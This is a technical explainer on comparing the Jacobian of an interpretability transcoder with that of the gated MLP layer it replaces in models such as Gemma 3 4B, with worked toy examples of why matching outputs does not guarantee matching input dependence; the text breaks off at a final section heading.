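# Comparing a transcoder's input dependence with the Jacobian of the MLP it replaces

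## Transcoders, Jacobians and the question the comparison answers

A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP layer of a language model. Interpretability researchers train it to give the same outputs as the layer from the same inputs, using units that are easier to understand than the layer's own, and then study it in place of the layer. However, two functions can agree on their outputs over a large body of text and still depend on different parts of their input. If the transcoder and the layer differ in this way, an account of the model based on the transcoder would be wrong about where information came from. Researchers can test for this directly by comparing the transcoder's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs) with the layer's.

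### What the layer reads and computes

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each. In Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, the vector has 2,560 entries. It starts as an embedding, a fixed vector for the token in question, and then passes through a stack of blocks, 34 of them in this model. Each block has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) then works on each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write block $l$ as two additions:

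$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Neither part overwrites anything. Each adds its output to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream.

The input to any MLP is therefore a sum of everything that came before it at that position. In block 22 (counting from zero), the sum has 46 terms: the embedding, the outputs of 23 attention layers and the outputs of 22 earlier MLPs. Asking what an MLP used on a given token means asking which of these terms its output depended on, and how strongly. Models usually rescale the residual stream to a standard size just before the MLP. Below, $x$ stands for this rescaled vector, which is the input to both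 the MLP and the transcoder.

Recent open models mostly use a gated MLP, a design that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, brought into transformers:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each turn the input into a longer list of numbers, 10,240 of them in Gemma 3 4B. The function $\sigma$ (GELU or SiLU, depending on the model) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero. The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Each product is one neuron's activation, so the activation depends on the input through both matrices. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ then adds up the neurons' contributions to give the output.

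The usual objection to explaining the model neuron by neuron is that a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts and a single concept is often spread over many neurons, so following one concept through an MLP means tracking thousands of small nonlinear contributions.

### The transcoder and its training

Dunefsky and colleagues replace the MLP with a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. It has an encoder and a decoder:

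$$z(x) = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each hidden unit is a feature. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder vector, the direction it reads from the input, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, the direction it writes to the output. The transcoder's output is the sum of the decoder vectors, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus a constant. A transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that decomposes a vector into features and then rebuilds the same vector, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

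Three choices of the activation function $\phi$ are common. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. JumpReLU has a positive threshold $\theta$ for each feature and sets everything below it to zero:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values at each token and discards the rest. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the advantage of a threshold with a feature whose encoder gives small positive values even when the concept is absent. ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias removes them but also shrinks every genuine activation, whereas a threshold removes them without shrinking the genuine ones. The activation function is part of the transcoder and has to be specified along with the weights. *Comparing Sparsified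 MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested a released Llama 3.2 1B transcoder whose documentation omits the activation function, and found a normalised error of 0.15 with TopK and 0.99 with ReLU.

The training loss generally has two terms:

$$L(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Dunefsky and colleagues took $S$ to be the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty), which also pushes down useful activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, working on sparse autoencoders, instead penalised the number of active features. A tiny change in a threshold doesn't change that number, so there is no ordinary gradient to train on, and they trained the thresholds using a smoothed estimate. TopK fixes the number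 of active features directly, so it needs no penalty. In all these versions, the loss depends only on the output values and on how many features are active or how strongly, and it has no term for derivatives.

Two numbers usually summarise the result. L0 is the average number of features active per token. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average output:

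$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

with $y$ the MLP's output, $\hat{y}$ the transcoder's and $\bar{y}$ the mean of $y$ over the data. Zero is perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than the constant guess. For a sense of scale, one of the Gemma 3 4B transcoders in Shabalin and Piotrowski's study has about 262,000 features, of which 47 are active on an average token.

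A researcher can also splice the transcoder into the model and measure how much the next-token predictions change. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this replacement, as opposed to reconstruction. Both measures depend only on outputs, but they can rank candidates differently. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and trained a linear correction on top, the result changed the predictions less than transcoders did, although its FVU was higher.

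### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, the token embeddings, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Its edges are the linear effects of nodes on one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLPs with transcoders because an MLP has no such simple edges. The effect of one direction in an MLP's input on one direction in its output runs through thousands of neurons and changes from token to token. With transcoders in place, and with attention patterns and normalisation factors held at the values they took on the prompt, the total input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The paper uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features contribute to the outputs of later MLPs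 as well as their own layer's. The open-source Circuit Tracer library started with one transcoder per layer, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. With either kind of transcoder, the graph doesn't use the derivative of the real MLP. Which nodes are upstream of a feature depends on the feature's encoder vector, which was trained to help reproduce the MLP outputs.

### The Jacobian, with a small example

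For a layer with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and outputs $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the Jacobian at a given input is the $m \times n$ matrix with entries

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}$$

A small change $\delta$ in the input changes the output by approximately $J\delta$, where the entry $J_{ij}$ of the Jacobian is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For one MLP in Gemma 3 4B, $J$ is a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix with about 6.5 million entries, and it changes from token to token because the MLP is nonlinear. Single coordinates of the residual stream rarely mean much, but $\delta$ can point in any direction. If it points along the output of a particular attention head, $J\delta$ approximates how the MLP's output changes when that head's output increases slightly.

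Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

and a substitute with a single feature, $z = \text{ReLU}(x_1/2)$, whose decoder vector is $(3, 1)$, so that its outputs are $3z$ and $z$. At the input $(2, 1)$ both give $(3, 1)$. Their Jacobians there are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{substitute}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

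The second column of the substitute's Jacobian is zero, since it ignores $x_2$ altogether. The real layer uses $x_2$ in both outputs. Moving the input shows the difference:

| Input | Layer's output | Substitute's output |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (4, 2) | (6, 2) | (6, 2) |
| (2, 1.5) | (3.5, 0.5) | (3, 1) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |

If the training data contained only positive inputs in which $x_1$ is twice $x_2$, the substitute would have an FVU of zero. It would also be sparser, with one active unit instead of the layer's two.

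Suppose we attribute the first output, 3, to the inputs by multiplying each input by its derivative. In the real layer, $x_1$ contributes 2 and $x_2$ contributes 1. In the substitute, $x_1$ contributes all 3. Both sets of contributions add up to the correct output, so checking the total does not reveal that one of them describes the wrong function. This is a minimal example of misattribution. In a language model, $x_1$ and $x_2$ might be the contributions of two attention heads, and a circuit traced through the substitute would omit the second head.

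### Mechanistic faithfulness

The substitute lacks mechanistic faithfulness. A replacement is mechanistically faithful to the degree that it computes its outputs the way the original does, and so responds the same way to perturbations. Ameisen and colleagues needed this concept because they add error terms to their replacement model so that it exactly reproduces the original's activations on the prompt. The outputs then agree automatically, so their agreement doesn't show whether the mechanisms are the same. They compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They also warn that even a transcoder with zero error on its training distribution might have learned a fundamentally different function from the model's.

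Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, traces the problem to researchers' shift from modelling vectors to modelling computations. A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains, and a poor choice of features makes that description awkward but not false. A transcoder describes a computation, and many computations can have the same result, as different sorting algorithms do. Olah thinks the problem is limited because each transcoder has to match the real layer's output after a single nonlinear step, which leaves far less room for a different method than matching only the whole model's final answer would. That is a fair point about the size of the problem, but in the two-input example the transcoder meets this constraint and still uses a different method.

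For a single layer, faithfulness can be computed. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues define it as how closely a replacement's response to input perturbations matches the MLP's. They note that for very small perturbations, this reduces to comparing the two Jacobians at each token and averaging. Comparing a transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's therefore tests whether small changes to the input change both outputs in the same way.

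### How the question arose

Researchers had suggested transcoders earlier without exploring them, and Dunefsky and colleagues first tested them thoroughly in 2024, on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They counted active features, measured how much the model's loss rose when the transcoder replaced the MLP, and judged, blind, whether features were interpretable. Of 50 transcoder features, 41 seemed interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. These were natural first tests for a new kind of dictionary, but they did not include the Jacobian comparison, so a transcoder with the wrong input dependence could pass all of them.

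In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported perturbation tests in which they altered activations in their replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. Because the test ran through the whole replacement model, it was hard to tell which layer's substitute caused them.

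Comparing Jacobians isolates one layer. Lindsey and colleagues did this in 2025 on an 18-layer research model, as part of a preliminary case for a different kind of replacement layer. In August of that year, Olah proposed training transcoders to match the MLP's Jacobian. He demonstrated the idea on a toy problem and asked readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Anthropic had not released the models behind its language-model measurements, but outside researchers got suitable transcoders when McDougall, Conmy and colleagues published *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski published a study of 13 open transcoders, with Jacobian comparisons for the Gemma ones. In one later layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3.

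## Why a transcoder can match the outputs and depend on the wrong inputs

A transcoder's training loss compares its outputs with the MLP's only on the training inputs. If those inputs never vary in some direction, the loss doesn't constrain how the output changes along it, and the transcoder's response there depends on its starting weights. Sparsity causes a separate problem, because one feature with the wrong input dependence can incur a smaller penalty than the several features needed to get it right.

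### Directions in which the data never varies

Consider again the first output of the small example layer, $y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, with training inputs that are all positive and in which $x_1$ is always twice $x_2$. On these inputs the layer simply adds $x_1$ and $x_2$. A linear substitute $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ matches it exactly whenever

$$2w_1 + w_2 = 3$$

The real weights, (1, 1), solve this equation, but so do infinitely many other pairs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers the error by changing the weights in small steps, and for a linear fit each step is a combination of input vectors. Every input here is a multiple of (2, 1), so the weights can only move in that direction. Where they end up depends on where they started:

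| Starting weights | Fitted weights | Credit to $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.2, 0.6) | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 0) | 3 and 0 |
| (0, 2) | (0.4, 2.2) | 0.8 and 2.2 |
| Real layer | (1, 1) | 2 and 1 |

All three fits have zero error on the training data. With a small penalty on the size of the weights, training would reach (1.2, 0.6) from any starting point, because that is the shortest weight vector that fits the data, but it wouldn't recover the real weights. The penalty spreads weight over inputs that rise and fall together, whichever of them the layer uses. If the real layer had used only $x_1$, with weights (1.5, 0), the penalised fit would still be (1.2, 0.6).

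He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, derive the general version for linear regression. When the data lies in a flat subspace, the loss has zero gradient with respect to the weights perpendicular to it, so those weights keep their initial values throughout training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which has the shape of a ReLU transcoder with a single output. They train only the first layer. If the data leaves out $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions, and $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active at some data point, then the gradient there has a component perpendicular to the data of length at least

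$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with high probability. With half the units active and half the directions missing, that is about 0.35, however long training continues. Smaller starting weights shrink this component, as does a penalty on squared weights. For a transcoder, however, shrinking it to zero is correct only if the MLP's own derivative in those directions is zero.

A direction in which the data never varies still matters for attribution, because crediting a single attention head means asking how the output would change if only that head's output changed. In the example, changing $x_1$ alone breaks the two-to-one relation and produces an input that never occurs in the data. The credit therefore depends on a derivative that the training data did not determine.

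### Directions in which the data varies a little

Exact relations like this one are an idealisation. Suppose instead that $x_2 = x_1/2 + \varepsilon$, where $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Now only the weights (1, 1) give zero error, and a linear fit would find them with enough data and training. But finding them reduces the error only slightly. A substitute that ignores $x_2$, with weights (1.5, 0), is wrong by exactly $\varepsilon$ on each input, so its FVU is about 0.004. A transcoder with an FVU of a few per cent could contain several mistakes of this kind without any of them being noticeable.

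The same reasoning works for any pair of linear maps. Let $D$ be the difference between the substitute's matrix and the layer's, and let the inputs have mean zero and variance $s_k^2$ along their principal directions $u_k$ (the perpendicular directions in which the data varies independently). Then the reconstruction error and the squared difference between the Jacobians are

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Dx \rVert^2 = \sum_k s_k^2\,\lVert D u_k \rVert^2, \qquad \lVert D \rVert_F^2 = \sum_k \lVert D u_k \rVert^2$$

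where $\lVert D \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $D$. A large mistake in a direction of low variance adds almost nothing to the first sum and counts in full in the second. This is why a transcoder can have a low FVU and a Jacobian that looks very different from the MLP's.

He et al. work out how much data and training time it takes to fit the weight along a direction in which the data varies little. If the data has standard deviation $\sigma$ in that direction and there are $N$ training points, the fitted weight has an error on the order of $1/(\sigma\sqrt{N})$, multiplied by a factor that grows with how badly a linear function fits the target. Gradient descent on a linear network needs time proportional to $1/\sigma^2$ to fit that weight. A direction with a tenth of the standard deviation thus needs about a hundred times as much data and a hundred times as much training.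 In their experiments, ReLU networks needed far more data than linear ones. So the gap between the two Jacobians is a matter of degree, and it should be largest in the directions that vary least.

### Curved data

The activations of a language model seem to lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. Matching the MLP's outputs everywhere on the manifold also matches its derivatives along the manifold, but does not guarantee a match in directions that leave it. In the two-input example, adding $c\,(x_1 - 2x_2)$ to the substitute changes the derivatives by $(c, -2c)$ without changing any output on the training data, for any $c$. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proves a general theorem. Given a smooth function and a manifold of lower dimension than the space around it, there is another smooth function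 that has the same values on the manifold but whose average derivative off it differs by any chosen matrix. The only restriction concerns directions that run along the manifold almost everywhere.

A theorem about smooth functions may not apply to the networks people train, so Mackey and colleagues also tested the idea on Llama 3.2 3B. They used the J-lens, a tool that lists the words associated with a hidden state using the average Jacobian from that layer to the last. By training a small add-on to one layer, they made the J-lens rank "toaster" first and "banana" 83rd on a sentence about bananas, while the model's next-token probabilities barely changed. Because they trained the add-on to do this, the experiment is evidence that a real network's derivatives off the manifold can change with little effect on its outputs, but not that ordinary training produces such changes. They also report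 that these derivatives are far from arbitrary in trained models, and that the J-lens became much less accurate when they removed them.

Testing a transcoder's outputs on fresh text does not show whether it depends on the right inputs, because activations from fresh text lie near the same manifold as the training activations. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) constructs a classifier that makes no errors on test data, yet its gradient lies along the manifold for half of the inputs and perpendicular to it for the other half.

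Since the data doesn't determine these derivatives, they seem to depend largely on the random starting weights. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) found that many small changes to a network's initial weights survive training almost unchanged. These changes have virtually no effect on outputs for ordinary data but a visible effect far away from it. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) makes a stronger claim about simple two-layer networks, that two of them trained in the same way on the same data should have nearly uncorrelated gradients off the manifold. A transcoder and its MLP have even less in common, because they differ in architecture and training loss, so there's little reason to expect their gradients to agree there by default. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw signs of this dependence on initialization in real transcoders,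 some of whose features stay close to their random initial directions.

*Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) describes a network's response off the manifold as "essentially undefined", but also reports that training a small image classifier aligned its Jacobian with the directions in which the data varies, so that a few of these directions accounted for a significant share of the Jacobian. If the same happens in a language model's MLP, less of its Jacobian lies in directions the data does not constrain, though how much less has to be measured.

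Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined GPT-2's transcoders near real data. They replaced words in a sentence with synonyms, collected the resulting activations at a layer, and considered all the points between them. They then used formal verification methods to bound the largest difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's over that region. They found a substantial gap in every layer, with larger gaps in later layers. If two functions nearly agree at one point and disagree much more at a nearby one, their derivatives must differ somewhere in between. This evidence about derivatives is indirect, though, because the region includes the original sentence, so the gap includes any error the transcoder already makes there.

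### Why sparsity favours combined features

Sparsity causes systematic errors in input dependence, whereas random starting weights would cause haphazard ones. Suppose several things tend to occur together in the input, and the MLP handles each of them separately. A transcoder could use one feature for each, all active at once, or a single feature that detects the whole combination and writes the sum of the separate features' outputs. The single feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, but it makes every part of the output depend on every part of the input.

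Olah built a toy model in which one can watch this happen. The layer to be imitated outputs the absolute value of each input coordinate, which takes exactly two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The first neuron handles positive values and the second handles negative ones. In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this data learned the two-ReLU solution almost exactly.

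Olah then replaced a fraction of the training inputs with copies of one point:

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$$

The absolute-value layer has no special treatment for $p$. But with $p$ making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature of the form

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(a\,p \cdot x - b)$$

which recognises $p$ and writes $p$. Olah calls it a datapoint feature.

Take $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and look only at the first three coordinates. At $x = p$ the dot product $p \cdot x$ is 3, the ReLU gives 1, and the output is $p$, which is exactly right. One feature is active, where the two-ReLU solution needs three. The Jacobians at $p$ are

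$$J_{\text{datapoint}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the real layer, each output depends only on its own input, but with the datapoint feature, each output depends equally on all three inputs. If the third input drops to 0.9, the layer's output becomes (1, 1, 0.9) and the feature's becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution for the first output would credit each of the three inputs with 1 and the bias with −2, even though the first input alone produces that output in the real layer.

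Even the size of the feature's Jacobian is arbitrary. The output at $p$ is right whenever $3a - b = 1$, so $a = 10$ and $b = 29$ work as well as $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, but they make the derivatives ten times as large. The copies of $p$ are identical, so they don't determine the slope. Ordinary inputs do little to determine it either. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the feature is active only when the first three coordinates add up to more than 2, which happens for one in 48 of the random inputs in which all three are nonzero.

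Other features also come to depend on the wrong inputs. The transcoder still needs features for the first three coordinates on ordinary inputs, but it gains sparsity at $p$ only if those features are inactive there. Olah found that their encoder vectors had rotated to achieve this. For example, the encoder $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$ is zero at $p$ and correct whenever $x_1$ is positive and the other two inputs are zero. At (0.8, 0.5, 0), however, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.8. The first output therefore depends on the second and third inputs even on data unrelated to $p$.

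### When the datapoint feature forms

Olah varied the share of repeated data and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and measured memorisation by how much more a feature writes along $p$ as a whole than along any single coordinate. The product of the two controlled the result. A simple calculation suggests why. The datapoint feature reduces the number of active features by two on a fraction $r$ of the inputs. If the penalty counts active features and has coefficient $\lambda$, this lowers the average penalty by $2\lambda r$. But the rotated features make errors on ordinary inputs, and those errors don't depend on $\lambda$ and hardly depend on $r$ when $r$ is small. The solution with the datapoint feature therefore has a lower total loss once $\lambda r$ passes some threshold.

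The result does not depend much on the exact penalty. Olah used a tanh penalty, as did Ameisen and colleagues, whose version takes the tanh of each feature's activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vector and a constant. Because tanh levels off, this approximates a count of active features, and the comparison at $p$ is close to 3 against 1. An L1 penalty weighted by decoder length gives 3 against $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, so combining still gives the lower penalty. With TopK, the limit on active features can be enough by itself to favor combining. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves this for a small sparse autoencoder that can use only one feature at a time, trained on data with two features that sometimes occur together. Mixing the two lowers its reconstruction error. At Olah's $p$, a transcoder limited to one active feature would have a squared error of 2 with the two-ReLU features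 and zero with the datapoint feature.

Olah has low confidence in these preliminary results, and it is unclear how well the toy model carries over to language models. In a language model, the residual stream at a token depends on all the text before it, so it repeats exactly only when a whole opening repeats. Near-repeats, such as boilerplate and stock phrases, are common, but they vary a little, which partly constrains the slope. Models also memorise text. If the MLP treats a repeated passage as a unit, a datapoint feature for that passage is faithful, so finding one in a transcoder does not show that the transcoder is unfaithful unless it is also compared with the MLP. In the toy model, where the right answer was known, penalising the difference between the Jacobians removed the datapoint feature.

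Training also does not always reach the solution that sparsity favours. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with nested features, where the ideal sparse solution merges features, at least in the two-feature case. None of the 200 merged the features, and none recovered the true ones. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true directions.

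*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) provides a closer test for transcoders. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP and only eight active at a time, so each MLP already had the form of a TopK transcoder. They then trained a transcoder on one of these layers with the same width and number of active features, which made a perfect copy possible. Its normalised error was 0.01, but its decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the closest real ones. This average probably overstates the problem on typical text, because it weights rare and common neurons equally and a transcoder can miss a rare neuron with little increase in error. It also compares the features' output directions, not their derivatives. Even so, the result shows that a transcoder's parts can differ considerably from the layer's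 when its error is only 1%.

### How far matching each layer limits the problem

Olah points out that each transcoder has to match its own layer's output, so a set of per-layer transcoders cannot compute the answer in layer 3 and output nothing in the next ten layers. Within a layer, each feature can only read one direction and write one direction, which leaves no room for a long alternative algorithm.

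The layer-by-layer constraint does not cover how outputs depend on inputs within each step. Olah compares the constraint to sorting, where two programs whose memory has to match after every operation are probably running the same algorithm. This argument is convincing if the programs have to sort many different lists. But if the test set repeats a single list, a program that plays back stored memory states will match at every step without comparing any numbers. The datapoint feature is a small version of this, and it satisfies the constraint perfectly at $p$. The argument is therefore strong only to the extent that the data varies in the directions to which one wants to assign credit. It is also weaker for cross-layer transcoders, where a single feature can replace a computation that the model carries out in several steps.

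## Computing the two Jacobians

Each Jacobian has an exact formula that fits in a few lines of code. Making sure that both describe the same inputs and outputs is harder, because models rescale their vectors around the MLP and published transcoders connect to the model at different points.

### Choosing the tokens

The Jacobian differs from token to token, so the comparison requires a sample of text. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran 64 sequences of 128 tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, through each model. They dropped the first three positions of each sequence, leaving 8,000 tokens. In a separate comparison of neurons with features, they dropped the first eight positions because activations near the start of a text can be extreme. From the 8,000 tokens in the Jacobian comparison, they also discarded any on which no feature was active or the MLP's Jacobian was practically zero,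 because cosine similarity is undefined when either matrix is zero.

The text should resemble what the researcher plans to trace. McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders for the base Gemma 3 models on text like the models' pretraining data, then finetuned them on chat responses for the instruction-tuned models. A test of the finetuned transcoders should therefore use conversations.

### The MLP's Jacobian

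Write $g = W_{\text{gate}}\,x$ for the gate signals and $u = W_{\text{up}}\,x$ for the second linear signals. Neuron $i$ has the activation $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, and the product rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla a_i = \sigma'(g_i)\,u_i\,w_{\text{gate},i} + \sigma(g_i)\,w_{\text{up},i}$$

where $w_{\text{gate},i}$ and $w_{\text{up},i}$ are the $i$-th rows of the two matrices. The first term is the effect of the input through the gate, and the second is its effect through the other signal. Multiplying by $W_{\text{down}}$ adds up the neurons:

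$$J_{\text{MLP}}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\Big[\text{diag}\big(\sigma'(g)\odot u\big)\,W_{\text{gate}} + \text{diag}\big(\sigma(g)\big)\,W_{\text{up}}\Big]$$

Here $\text{diag}(s)$ is a square matrix with the numbers $s$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it multiplies each neuron's row by that neuron's number.

For example, a neuron whose gate input is $x_1$, whose second signal is $x_2$ and whose gate function $\sigma$ is SiLU has activation $\sigma(3) \times 2 = 5.72$ at the input (3, 2). Its derivative there is $\sigma'(3) \times 2 = 2.18$ with respect to $x_1$ and $\sigma(3) = 2.86$ with respect to $x_2$.

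When the gate signal is large and positive, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$ and $\sigma'(g_i)$ is close to 1, so the gradient is roughly $u_i\,w_{\text{gate},i} + g_i\,w_{\text{up},i}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strongly active neurons are mostly in this regime, with $u_i$ positive about as often as negative. If the two signals are also similar in size, the gradient points along $w_{\text{up},i} + w_{\text{gate},i}$ or $w_{\text{up},i} - w_{\text{gate},i}$, depending on the sign of $u_i$. A strongly active neuron therefore has something like the single encoder vector of a transcoder feature. To look for neurons inside a transcoder, one compares the transcoder's encoder vectors with these two directions.

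### The transcoder's Jacobian

For a feature $f$ with encoder vector $e_f$ and decoder vector $d_f$, the transcoder's Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{f\ \text{active at}\ x} d_f\,e_f^{\top}$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is entry $i$ of $d_f$ times entry $j$ of $e_f$. The activation values do not appear in the sum because ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all have a slope of 1 for active features. A barely active feature therefore adds as much to the Jacobian as it would if it were strongly active. In a gated MLP, by contrast, a neuron's gradient grows with its gate and second signals.

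McDougall and colleagues released their transcoders with and without a skip connection, a matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ that maps the input directly to the output. The Jacobian of a skip transcoder is the sum plus $W_{\text{skip}}$, which is the same on every token.

The formula treats the set of active features as fixed, which is correct for small enough changes at almost every input. But a JumpReLU feature jumps from 0 to its threshold $\theta$ when its pre-activation crosses $\theta$, which changes the transcoder's output by $\theta\,d_f$. With TopK, a small change can replace the weakest active feature with the strongest inactive one. If both have values near $z$, the output jumps by about $z\,(d_{\text{new}} - d_{\text{old}})$. The Jacobian doesn't include either kind of jump, even when the token is very close to a point where one occurs. A ReLU feature rises continuously from zero, so only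 its slope changes suddenly.

The activation function also determines which features are in the sum. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes a set of open Qwen 3 transcoders with 163,840 features per layer as ReLU, but Shabalin and Piotrowski list what appears to be the same release as JumpReLU. With ReLU, the sum would also include every feature whose value lies between zero and its JumpReLU threshold.

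### Before or after the normalisation

Let $r$ be the residual stream just before the MLP. The models discussed here rescale it with RMSNorm:

$$x = \gamma \odot \frac{r}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_j r_j^2}$$

where $n$ is the length of the vector and $\gamma$ is a list of learned weights. The Gemma 3 transcoders read $x$, as do the Qwen 3 ones in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*. However, the two open cross-layer transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined read $r$. Before comparing their encoder vectors with neurons, the two researchers multiplied the neurons' input directions by $\gamma$, entry by entry.

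To convert a Jacobian with respect to $x$ into one with respect to $r$, we multiply column $j$ by $\gamma_j/\rho$. This treats $\rho$ as a constant, as attribution graphs do. But $\rho$ depends on $r$, and scaling $r$ by a positive factor leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged. If we include this dependence, both Jacobians are zero along $r$, so they cannot disagree there. Either convention is valid, but a comparison meant to test attribution graphs should hold $\rho$ fixed.

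Gemma 3 also normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and its transcoders predict the vector after this second normalisation. Shabalin and Piotrowski nevertheless compared the Jacobians before this normalisation because, in many layers, fewer than ten neurons or features align with the vector of normalisation weights and dominate the cosine similarity. They left the MLP's Jacobian as it was and divided each entry of the decoder vectors by the normalisation weight for that coordinate.

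Cosine similarity depends on products of entries, so large weights count heavily. Suppose one output coordinate has a weight of 50 and the other 2,559 have a weight of 1. If the rows of the Jacobian were otherwise equal in size, its row would contribute 2,500 times as much to the squared norm as any other row, and about as much as all the others combined. A score computed after the normalisation could largely reflect how well the transcoder handles that one coordinate.

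The normalisation also divides the output by its own size, and dividing by the weights doesn't undo this. If we hold that size fixed, the division scales each token's Jacobian by a single number, which doesn't affect the cosine. But the function the transcoder learned to copy includes this division. That function's output always has the same size before the weights are applied, so its true Jacobian has no component along that output. Even a perfect copy would therefore score somewhat below 1 against the MLP's Jacobian under this convention.

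### A factor of two along the input

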